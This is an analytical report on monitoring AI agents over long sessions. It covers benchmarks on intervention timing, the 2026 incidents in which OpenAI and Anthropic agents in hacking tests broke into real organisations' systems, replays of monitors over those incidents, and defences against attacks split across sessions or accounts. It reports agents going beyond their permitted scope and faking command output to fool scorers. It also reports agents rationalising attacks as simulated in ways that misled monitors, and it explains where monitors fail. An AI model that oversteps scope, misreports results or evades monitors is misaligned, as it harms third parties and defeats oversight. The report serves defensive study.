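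The test's design partly explains the early alarms, because the monitor can interrupt at every step and its first interruption is final. Alarming vocabulary also contributes. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early interruptions moved into the right window, compared with only 25 to 27 for each of three open-weight models. They take this as evidence that the closed models respond to the developing risk and not just to keywords, but it is also evidence that keywords had been setting off Gemini's early alarms.

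Measuring time in seconds instead of steps causes a different problem. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) notes that the time between an agent's actions can vary a hundredfold between deployments because of slow tests or waits for human approval. A threshold tuned to clock time either alarmed constantly or never alarmed. Triggers that responded to changes avoided this problem, but none matched the moments when human annotators would have intervened.

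The most useful results for recent models come from Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*. They trained a monitor to time its interventions and compared it with other monitors on 4,033 sessions from five test sets. For each unsafe session, they marked the last step at which an intervention could still prevent the harm.

| Monitor | Unsafe sessions not stopped in time | Safe sessions flagged |
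|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, eight billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, four billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| ShieldAgent, a guard model | 4.7% | 65.3% |

The middle column counts any alarm up to the last preventable step as a success, even one raised before any sign of danger. ShieldAgent's 4.7% is therefore misleading in the same way as the pattern rules' 86% recall. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are better evidence of skill, but both models flag more than one in ten safe sessions.

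### Predicting misconduct from innocent steps

*PreAct-Bench* tests whether monitors can predict if a session will end in misconduct when they see only the steps before the first openly unethical one. GPT-5-mini wrote the 1,000 paired sessions, which have five to ten steps each and cover academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Both sessions in a pair have the same task, but in one the agent has a hidden objective, such as steering PhD admissions towards favoured applicants. Each early step looks defensible by itself, and the researchers reworded phrases that hinted at deception.

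| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 0.796 |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 |
| Always answering "unethical" | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 0.588 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.175 to 0.261 |

GPT-5-mini scored 0.852, but on sessions it had written itself. The human score comes from a sample of the sessions, and the researchers had removed the weakest annotators.

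A monitor that always answers "unethical" catches every bad session and is right half the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or 0.667. Two small models scored almost exactly that. F1 therefore favours monitors that flag freely, which is why Gemma 3 27B ranks above GPT-5.4. Gemma caught 86% of the bad sessions, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 14% of the good ones. GPT-5.4 caught 69% with no false alarms. On real traffic, where nearly every session is harmless, GPT-5.4 would be the much better monitor.

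Even so, a clean record over 1,000 harmless sessions would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, if one session in 100,000 were bad, about one in 430 of GPT-5.4's alarms would be real.

Switching on reasoning lowered the score of every Qwen3 model tested, by 0.100 for the 8B model and 0.208 for the 30B. In their reasoning about the bad sessions they missed, the models mostly assessed steps one at a time or trusted anything that followed a formal procedure. At a base rate of 8%, reasoning raised the 8B model's precision from 45% to 83%, though the model also missed more bad sessions. With reasoning on, the 30B model missed 52% of bad sessions instead of 27% and gained no precision. However, o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the best timing among the judges in *StepShield*, so reasoning doesn't make monitors worse as a general rule.

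Prediction also gets much harder further from the act. Gemma 3 27B's average score fell from 0.839 to about 0.26 when it was given only the first 40% of the innocent steps.

These sessions are predictable because the hidden objective shaped them from the start. GPT-5-mini wrote the early steps of each bad session with that objective already set, much as the operators of a planned attack know why they want a list of hosts. Hijacked and overreaching agents start without such a purpose, so the first 500 steps of the payment session could be identical to those of a harmless session, in which case no monitor could predict the turn from them. *The Oversight Gap* tested monitors on records that contained nothing to distinguish the two cases, and the monitors' accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as sessions grew from 2 to 64 messages.

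### Acting before anything forbidden has happened

The main reason to act on a prediction is that some harm can't be undone. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, about 75% of the unsafe actions were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk, so waiting for the agent to voice a doubt would rarely help. But a blocking monitor doesn't need to predict a database deletion, because it receives the deletion command before the command runs. Prediction is more useful when the monitor reads the record after a delay, or when harm builds up through steps that the monitor would allow individually.

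The argument against stopping a session on a prediction is that it interrupts permitted work and prevents the operator from learning whether the prediction was right. If a monitor ended the payment investigation at step 300, nobody would learn whether the agent would have logged in to the other system. To measure the monitor's precision on live sessions, the operator would have to let some flagged sessions continue under supervision.

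Experiments give predictive blocking only partial support. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had a language model predict the consequences of an agent's proposed actions and blocked those with bad predicted consequences. On digital office tasks, this raised the safety scores of all four agents tested, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. It also lowered task completion for three of them, by up to 8.4 points, and used about six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, only one of the four agents completed a larger share of tasks with confirmed safety when blocking was used.

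Some of the benefit did not come from foresight. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts' content with irrelevant text for one agent, its safety score rose another 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5. Obstructing an agent makes it safer because it does less. The forecasts also tended to miss more of the risks several actions ahead.

Good timing doesn't guarantee a useful intervention either. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated robot monitors in 15 combinations of monitor and setting. The monitors passed 61 of 75 assessments of detection and timing, but in every combination, acting on their alarms was no better than never intervening. It was better than acting on random alarms at the same rate in only five combinations. Robots fail differently from software agents, but the finding that an alarm's value depends on the action it triggers should apply to both.

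That suggests matching the response to how far the danger has developed. Gu and colleagues trained their monitor with the following rewards:

| Stage of the session | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of danger | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the first sign, before a violation | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the violation, with harm still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the violation, before the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
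| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Under this schedule, the monitor does better to ask a question when it suspects a problem and to stop the agent once it is about to break a rule. The training only partly worked. The smaller model first intervened at the last preventable step, or one step before it, in 59% of unsafe sessions. It intervened earlier than that in about 20%, and too late or never in 21%.

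When a monitor predicts a turn, the right response is to ask the engineer a question, because the answer is useful whether or not the prediction is correct. Suppose the agent in the payment example finds the password and then looks up the address of an unrelated system. It has done nothing forbidden. Asking the engineer whether that system is part of the task might take a minute. If the engineer says no, the monitor has an explicit limit to enforce when the agent proposes the login at step 501, and it no longer has to predict what the agent will do.

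## The 2026 incidents and what monitors made of them

In 2026, agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The records run to thousands of actions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since run monitors over some of their own records, which is the closest thing yet to a field trial on long sessions. These cases are hard for monitors because the tests asked the agents to attack something. The permitted steps already looked offensive, and only the test's scope separated them from the harmful ones.

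### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The intrusion into Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in isolated environments without its usual cyber safeguards, to measure the most its models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server that many sessions shared.

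OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes warnings that go back two months before the breach:

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left each other notes on the package server | No alert reported | Training continued |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw the notes and the forbidden access | No response reported |
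| 26–27 June | Made themselves administrators of the server and scanned the network | A security tool reported a port sweep | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders to the outage found the takeover | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | No alert reported | The tests continued |
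| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure | A security tool reported unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs that day |

In June, responders traced the port sweep alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The alarm was correct, and responders had much of the explanation two weeks before the breach, but the run continued. Port sweeps are normal in hacking tests, which may be why nobody considered this one serious. The takeover of the server in July led to repairs, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board.

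The first confidential data left Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. Identifying the Hugging Face intrusion took even longer, because the alert concerned the separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff connected the two a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The intrusion was long over by then. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

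### Where the turn lay

On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and tried to break through the package server to reach the internet. The attempt failed, but it was already an attack on a system outside the agent's task. The notes that agents left on the server on 12 May are less clearly an attack. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so leaving a note required no break-in and looks more like misuse of a tool. The takeover of 26 June was clearly an attack. A monitor that flagged only attacks on other companies would have flagged nothing until July.

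These events happened in different sessions, however, and a turn to offensive action happens within a single session. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board from 8 to 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. There were therefore hundreds of turns, and many came before any agent targeted Hugging Face, because agents were already trying to tamper with the software they thought would score them.

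The scope was clearer than in the payment example. Each agent's instructions told it to use one specified flaw and said that other approaches would fail. Agents often acknowledged in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face went beyond this scope. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part and a few that limited what they did, but such reservations rarely made much difference. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person and none tried to.

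This is unusually good evidence for a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because the monitor doesn't have to infer the agent's scope if the agent states that it is leaving it. The counts are approximate, though, because METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information.

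The agents' tasks help explain why so many turned to offensive action. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's makers that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Only 22% of the tasks were unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models had solved some of those targets in an unintended way.

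Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed the agent. This may be partly because an agent that works longer has more chances to come across the board. The published figures don't show whether the risk at each step also rises.

A designer using Shiryaev's rule could raise the assumed chance of a turn when an agent has failed for a long time at a task that may be impossible. The adjustment would have to be small, because engineers' agents also spend hours failing to fix things, and nearly all of them keep to their task.

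### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents on 30 July. In August the company found a fourth, which had happened in January. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, in which the agent must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts said that there was no internet access and set no limits on where the agent could look for the secret, but a configuration error had left internet access open.

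The seven runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic has since studied three of the incidents in depth:

- **Claude Mythos 5** reached the internet at about action 30. At about action 67 it committed itself to planting a malicious package in a public software registry, and it spent most of the next 1,300 actions trying to get an account there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
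- **An internal research model** worked on its assigned target until the test environment shut that machine down. At about action 764 it started on neighbouring machines, which belonged to unrelated organisations, and it broke into one of them. It stopped at action 1,238, when it recognised the name of a real company.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** spent about 1,800 actions on its assigned target without success. At action 1,816 it found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account. Three other runs attacked the same company.

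In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

The Opus 4.7 run is the nearest real counterpart to the payment investigation, since both have a long stretch of permitted activity followed by a late turn. A detector that compares an agent's later behaviour with its earlier behaviour would have had little evidence of the turn, because the agent was attacking something throughout and the useful change was in whose system it was attacking.

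Mythos 5 turned to offensive action so early that there was hardly any benign behavior to use as a baseline, but it took over 1,300 actions to publish the package. A monitor that needed several hundred steps to raise the alarm would have been slow by any of the usual timing measures, yet it could still have prevented the worst of the harm.

### Real or simulated, permitted or not

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been writing that everything around them was simulated, and the prompt gave them a reason to think so. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

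In several experiments, Mythos 5 reached a different conclusion about whether the systems were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, they labelled 79% as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions, described the results as part of the simulation for 72%, and didn't address the question for the rest. The gap was smaller for the research model while it was testing whether its internet was real. Fresh copies labelled 66% of those results as likely real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

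Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed itself to the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

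Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When Anthropic interrupted replays of its attack with questions, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had authorisation. When asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that nobody had. A notice on the target's system saying access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%. An official-looking record showing that the company was real made no difference.

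In July, Anthropic was optimistic partly because the research model had stopped on its own. In replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

A monitor therefore needs its own information about scope, because the agent judges scope less reliably once it has started on a course of action. No prompt in these exercises listed the permitted systems, so a monitor had nothing to check an address against. Reminders of scope also become less effective within a few actions. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the scope came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when three of its own actions came in between.

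### The AISI tests

AISI's incident shows that cutting off the internet would not settle which actions are in scope. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. An alarm for unexpected internet access would have caught the Anthropic cases early, but it would not have gone off here because the access was expected.

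From 25 to 28 July, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated corporate networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took these actions. In the most serious case, according to AISI's statement in Out-Law, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press for its approval. According to the institute's technical report, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

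### Replaying the monitors

Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the three incidents it had studied in depth. None had been active at the time. The table shows the results beside the action at which each model made its harmful decision:

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful decision | Action 67 | Action 764 | Action 1,816 |
| Cyber classifiers, given the whole record | Fired within 7,000 tokens | Fired within 7,000 tokens | Fired within 7,000 tokens |
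| Cyber classifiers, given actions only | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 7% denied | 55% denied |
| Offline monitor, with chain of thought | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged, no rate given | About 50% flagged during the attack |
| Offline monitor, without chain of thought | About 50% flagged | Nothing flagged | Not reported |

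The cyber classifiers have the best score but provide the least information about the turn to offensive action. They fired on the instructions, before any agent had acted, probably because the instructions describe an offensive exercise. They would presumably also fire on every honest run of the same exercise.

Anthropic also scored the actions without the instructions, and many of the flagged steps came before the model had reached the internet. In the Opus 4.7 run, a 40% flag rate spread evenly over the session would mean more than 700 flags before action 1,816. Flags this early count as premature alarms under the timing measures used for benchmarks. The classifiers would still stop a customer from running such an attack, since one flag is enough to end a session.

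Auto mode, the blocking monitor in Claude Code, is a better test because it has to judge individual actions. Anthropic concludes that it would have caught two of the three incidents. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from about 9% to 99%. Anthropic says auto mode would have missed the research model's run because it looked like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode is instructed not to block an exercise's intended activities. That rule is sensible, but the monitor didn't know which machines belonged to the exercise.

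An agent changes course after a denial, so the percentages don't show how a session would have gone if actions had actually been blocked. Anthropic tested this with a limited number of replays. Opus 4.7 generally stopped pursuing the real target and went back to reconnaissance. The research model rarely persisted after a block, though it would seldom have been blocked, since 93% of its actions were allowed. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again.

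Anthropic also relies on a rule that brings in the user after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, three in a row would come after about 7 actions at Mythos 5's rate, 11 at Opus 4.7's and 3,100 at the research model's. But the rule would have added little here, because these were unattended runs of many hours and an agent carries on when it has no user to ask.

Anthropic reports that its newest blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It built the monitors in response to the incidents, to detect escapes from test environments, so a fairer test would use cases that the designers had not seen.

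In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, Auto-review, a second agent that checks Codex's requests to leave its sandbox, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions it tested or how often Auto-review flagged permitted actions in them.

### What the agent's reasoning does to a monitor

The offline monitor gives the clearest result of the replays, because Anthropic changed only what the monitor could read. The monitor is a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, and is meant mainly to catch sabotage. When it could read the chain of thought, it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic thinks it would have missed the incident. It flagged about 50% when it could read only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to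 treat the attack as permitted.

In the research model's run, the chain of thought instead helped the monitor. The monitor flagged the incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The actions and results alone did not make it obvious that anyone outside the exercise had been hurt. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would therefore prevent one miss but cause another.

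Running the monitor both ways and investigating when either version raises an alarm would have caught both incidents. This would roughly double the computation required, and the false alarm rate could be as high as the sum of the two versions' rates. Disagreement between the versions would also be informative. If a session looks like an attack until the monitor reads the agent's explanation, a person should check whether the explanation is true.

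Human and AI investigators both had trouble with evidence that came from the models they were investigating. Anthropic's July account had relied on what the models said about their situation. METR and Redwood used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, and these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

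OpenAI's main claim about detection is that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents on the message board were often frank about what they were doing, and OpenAI likewise describes its models as highly explicit when they plan to deceive an automated grader. But a monitor that works well on such agents could still miss one that reasons like Mythos 5.

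The detection delay is also unclear from the claim. A page one day before the breach would have come early on 10 July, two days after the agents regained internet access and two weeks after they took over the package server. OpenAI doesn't say when the page would have gone out or how many false pages the monitor would have sent in the meantime. METR and Redwood did not check, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope of their investigation. A page also helps only if its recipient acts on it, and the staff who answered the 27 June alert did not. OpenAI has since written stricter rules for such cases.

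Tool results can also mislead a monitor. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. All the examples it saw were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. But OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records or different runs. A monitor is more reliable if some of its evidence comes from a system that the agent can't reach, such as a network log kept elsewhere.

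### The cost to legitimate exercises

All these replays used sessions the companies already knew to be attacks, and the companies chose which monitors to test and what counted as catching the incident. Such a test can estimate recall but not how many benign sessions the same monitor would interrupt, which may decide whether anyone uses it in security work. Anthropic runs neither the cyber classifiers nor auto mode in its cyber evaluations because they flag too much. That is why they were absent from these runs, and the same reason would apply to the next evaluation.

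When METR and Redwood began analysing the Hugging Face transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's cyber classifiers interfered with their work, even though reading the record of an attack in order to explain it is clearly defensive work. OpenAI had to give the investigators access without the classifiers.

How much false alarms matter depends heavily on how common harmful runs are. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six and flagged 1% of the harmless runs would raise about 1,400 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 236 would be real. In AISI's tests, ten of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, so about nine in ten of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A strict monitor, even a crude one, is easy to justify for tests like AISI's, which combine aggressive models with open internet access.

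The behaviour is less common in newer models but has not disappeared. In a simulated version of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary use.

Anthropic could supply much of the missing evidence from records it already has. The Opus 4.7 run contains about 1,800 actions against a permitted target, followed by an attack on a real company using similar methods. If auto mode denied as large a share of actions before action 1,816 as after it, then its 55% denial rate reflects a tendency to block hacking whether or not the target is permitted, and a change detector built on those denials would miss the turn. A clear rise in denials at that point would be the first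 good sign that a deployed monitor can distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

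## Attacks spread over several sessions or accounts

The monitors in these replays had access to the complete record of a session. That may not be enough to detect an attack if the attacker spreads the work over several sessions or accounts, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did.

Suppose an attacker splits the payment example across two accounts. Under the first, an agent diagnoses the timeouts and reports what the configuration files contain, including the password. Under the second, a user gives another agent that password and the address of the other system, and asks it to check the disks. Each session looks routine on its own, and only someone who knows that the password came from the first session can see the intrusion.

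### When one record is not enough

Even a perfect monitor that reads one session record at a time will miss an attack spread over several sessions or accounts if no single record contains enough evidence to distinguish the attack from harmless work. The monitor's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most D, the total variation distance between attack records and harmless records. D is the largest difference, over all sets of possible records, between how often an attack produces a record in the set and how often harmless work does. If D is 5 percentage points, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless records can flag at most 6% of the attack's records.

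A task split within one session doesn't meet this condition, because a monitor with memory can connect the parts. The Hugging Face breach didn't meet it either. The agents used a shared message board, but they often wrote in their own sessions that they were going out of scope.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured what attackers gain from separate sessions. They gave nine models the same two harmful goals, divided into parts, and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the goal required. Runs succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts came in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single session, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. The gain varied by model, and separate sessions made two of the nine no more vulnerable.

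### Pooling one account's sessions

The simplest remedy is to link sessions by account. Isak and Dressman's detector checks the model's output in each session against an expert-written list of components that an attack would need. It adds any it finds to the account's inventory and flags the account once the inventory covers enough of one attack. On 336 test cases, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks at 96.2% precision, while using the inventory caught 75.0% at about 95% precision.

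The inventory never shrinks, so harmless work can also fill it. A web developer might build a login page one month and a program that sends email the next, and a phishing kit uses both. The experts also have to anticipate each kind of attack, and the test covered only two kinds.

Giving a model all of an account's sessions at once works less well than giving it a selection of messages. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested three ways of reading 26 attacks that another model had reworded so that each session looked harmless on its own. A model that read each session separately caught 14 attacks. The same model caught 13 when it read the whole log, though every log fitted easily into its input, and 19 when it read only the 50 highest-ranked messages. With the selected messages, it also wrongly flagged three of 14 harmless cases designed to resemble attacks, compared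 with seven for the whole log and nine for separate sessions. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the evidence from single sessions that a good selection can be better than a full record.

An earlier defence in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests. With the stronger of two judges, this raised the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one from 71% to 86%. Large amounts of harmless filler still increased false positives.

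All three methods need a stable identifier. A monitor that links sessions only by account loses its accumulated evidence each time an attacker changes accounts, although switching takes some effort and may itself look unusual.

### Clustering similar activity across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, link sessions by content. In their test attack, a supervising model holds the harmful goal and gives other agents narrow tasks that it describes as ordinary engineering. The monitor receives only those agents' records. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught about 20% of these attacks, compared with nearly all attacks split within one session.

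Their defence adds three operations to a standard monitor:

1. The standard monitor gives each new request, together with its session so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A separate model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The software compares it with the average embedding of each existing cluster, then adds the request to the nearest cluster or starts a new one. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates.
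3. A language model reviews the request alongside the most suspicious related entries, including entries from other accounts, and allows or refuses it. This happens only if the request itself scores high or the cluster has accumulated enough evidence, meaning that several entries are suspicious and their highest scores add up to more than a threshold.

Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier session. About 99% of requests go through with negligible added delay, and the remaining 1% or so account for most of the review work.

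For the tests, Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless coding-agent and web sessions, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the 100-to-1 ratio, one stream had 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
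|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clustering, lower thresholds | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |

In the 100-to-1 traffic, clustering also caught attacks about 30% earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2. But this measure counts every step of a missed attack, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks.

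According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows. The gain in attacks caught was 6 to 12 points at the smaller scale and about 11 at the larger, but the false positive rates also differ between the two scales, so the table doesn't show this trend directly. False alarms are a clearer problem, because refusing 1.47% of 27,200 harmless conversations means about 400 wrongful refusals, compared with only 272 harmful conversations in the stream. Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic.

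The test may also overstate how well the clustering works. One system wrote all the attack tasks, while the harmless sessions came from other collections, so the clusters may partly reflect that system's phrasing. A real attacker's software could leave similar traces, but the attacker could change those more easily than the goal.

Six red-teamers with full access to the defence attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They found that differences in wording could spread an attack across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster too long and caused false alarms. The final version therefore checks several related clusters and reviews only the most suspicious entries. The exercise also showed that clustering helps against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same text under different accounts.

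### TwinGate: matching requests without identities

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider has no reliable account or address information. Their system handles chatbot requests, not agent sessions, and calculates two embeddings for each request. The first represents the request's literal meaning. The second comes from a model trained to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together and keep harmless requests away from them.

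If a new request means nearly the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats the earlier verdict. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request. The first rule protects people who repeat a common harmless question, but it would also repeat a mistaken block.

The dataset has 3.62 million requests, including fragments of about 8,700 harmful goals and 250,000 harmless ones. The same three models split both kinds of goal, which makes it harder for the system to tell them apart by writing style. On goals left out of training, TwinGate caught 77% while blocking under 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so an attacker typically got one or two answers. The system can process over 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors.

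Its false positive rate is per request, whereas Brown and colleagues' rate is per conversation, so the two aren't directly comparable. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would give a 63% chance of at least one false block over the 500 harmless steps of the payment session.

A block requires only one similar earlier request, even if nobody had judged that request harmful. Requiring three would protect more users from being blocked over a chance resemblance, but it cut recall to 51% and delayed the first block to request 4.11 on average.

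### When pooling helps and when it hurts

Pooling sessions can both help and hurt detection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of ordinary sessions and 20% of the sessions in a distributed attack, with independent errors, and the software pools sessions in groups of 20. If one flag were enough to raise an alarm, 64% of harmless groups would raise a false alarm. The table shows the results for stricter thresholds.

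| Sessions in the group | Flags needed | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary sessions | 4 | 1.6% |
| 20 sessions of one attack | 4 | 59% |
| 20 sessions of unrelated security testers, with 20% flagged | 4 | 59% |
| 20 sessions of one attack and 180 ordinary ones | 18 | 10% |

Pooling helps in the second row because the weak signals share a cause, the attack. The testers' flags also share a cause, their profession, and a count of flags can't distinguish that from a common plan. Each of these testers has a 20% chance of being flagged, but together they have a 59% chance of looking like a coordinated attack. The group in the last row is so broad that the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms near 1%, and ordinary sessions then hide most of the evidence.

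Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, found that look-alike requests with different goals interfere with matching more than sheer volume does. They trained a search model to find requests that serve the same hidden goal and tested it on a store of 50,000 real user queries. Its top match was correct 95.7% of the time. Adding fragments of 24 other goals reduced this to 91.0%, but adding five similar requests with different goals for each test request reduced it to 77.2%. This may help explain why clustering gets harder as real traffic grows, since more users also bring more look-alikes.

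Many engineers work on payment services, so a shared topic is weak evidence that two sessions belong together. The evidence is much stronger if a password found in one account's session appears in a second account's prompt an hour later, though the two users could still be colleagues. A provider could check for such matches by comparing keyed hashes (scrambled codes) of the passwords, without keeping the passwords themselves. This check would miss an attacker who passes only general knowledge between accounts.

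### Privacy and wrongful grouping

Clustering across accounts requires a provider to keep and search records of people it has no reason to suspect. In Brown and colleagues' system, the reviewing model receives excerpts from other users' sessions, so one company's logs could affect whether an unrelated user's request is allowed. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems a real deployment would have to solve.

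TwinGate doesn't link requests to named people, but it still needs a history of the requests. One graphics processor can hold about six million of them, or roughly an hour of traffic at 1,700 requests a second. Sun and colleagues merged similar old requests and kept most of the performance with a quarter of the history, but performance fell severely with a tenth. Deleting records sooner protects users' privacy, but it also helps an attacker who waits for earlier requests to be deleted before continuing.

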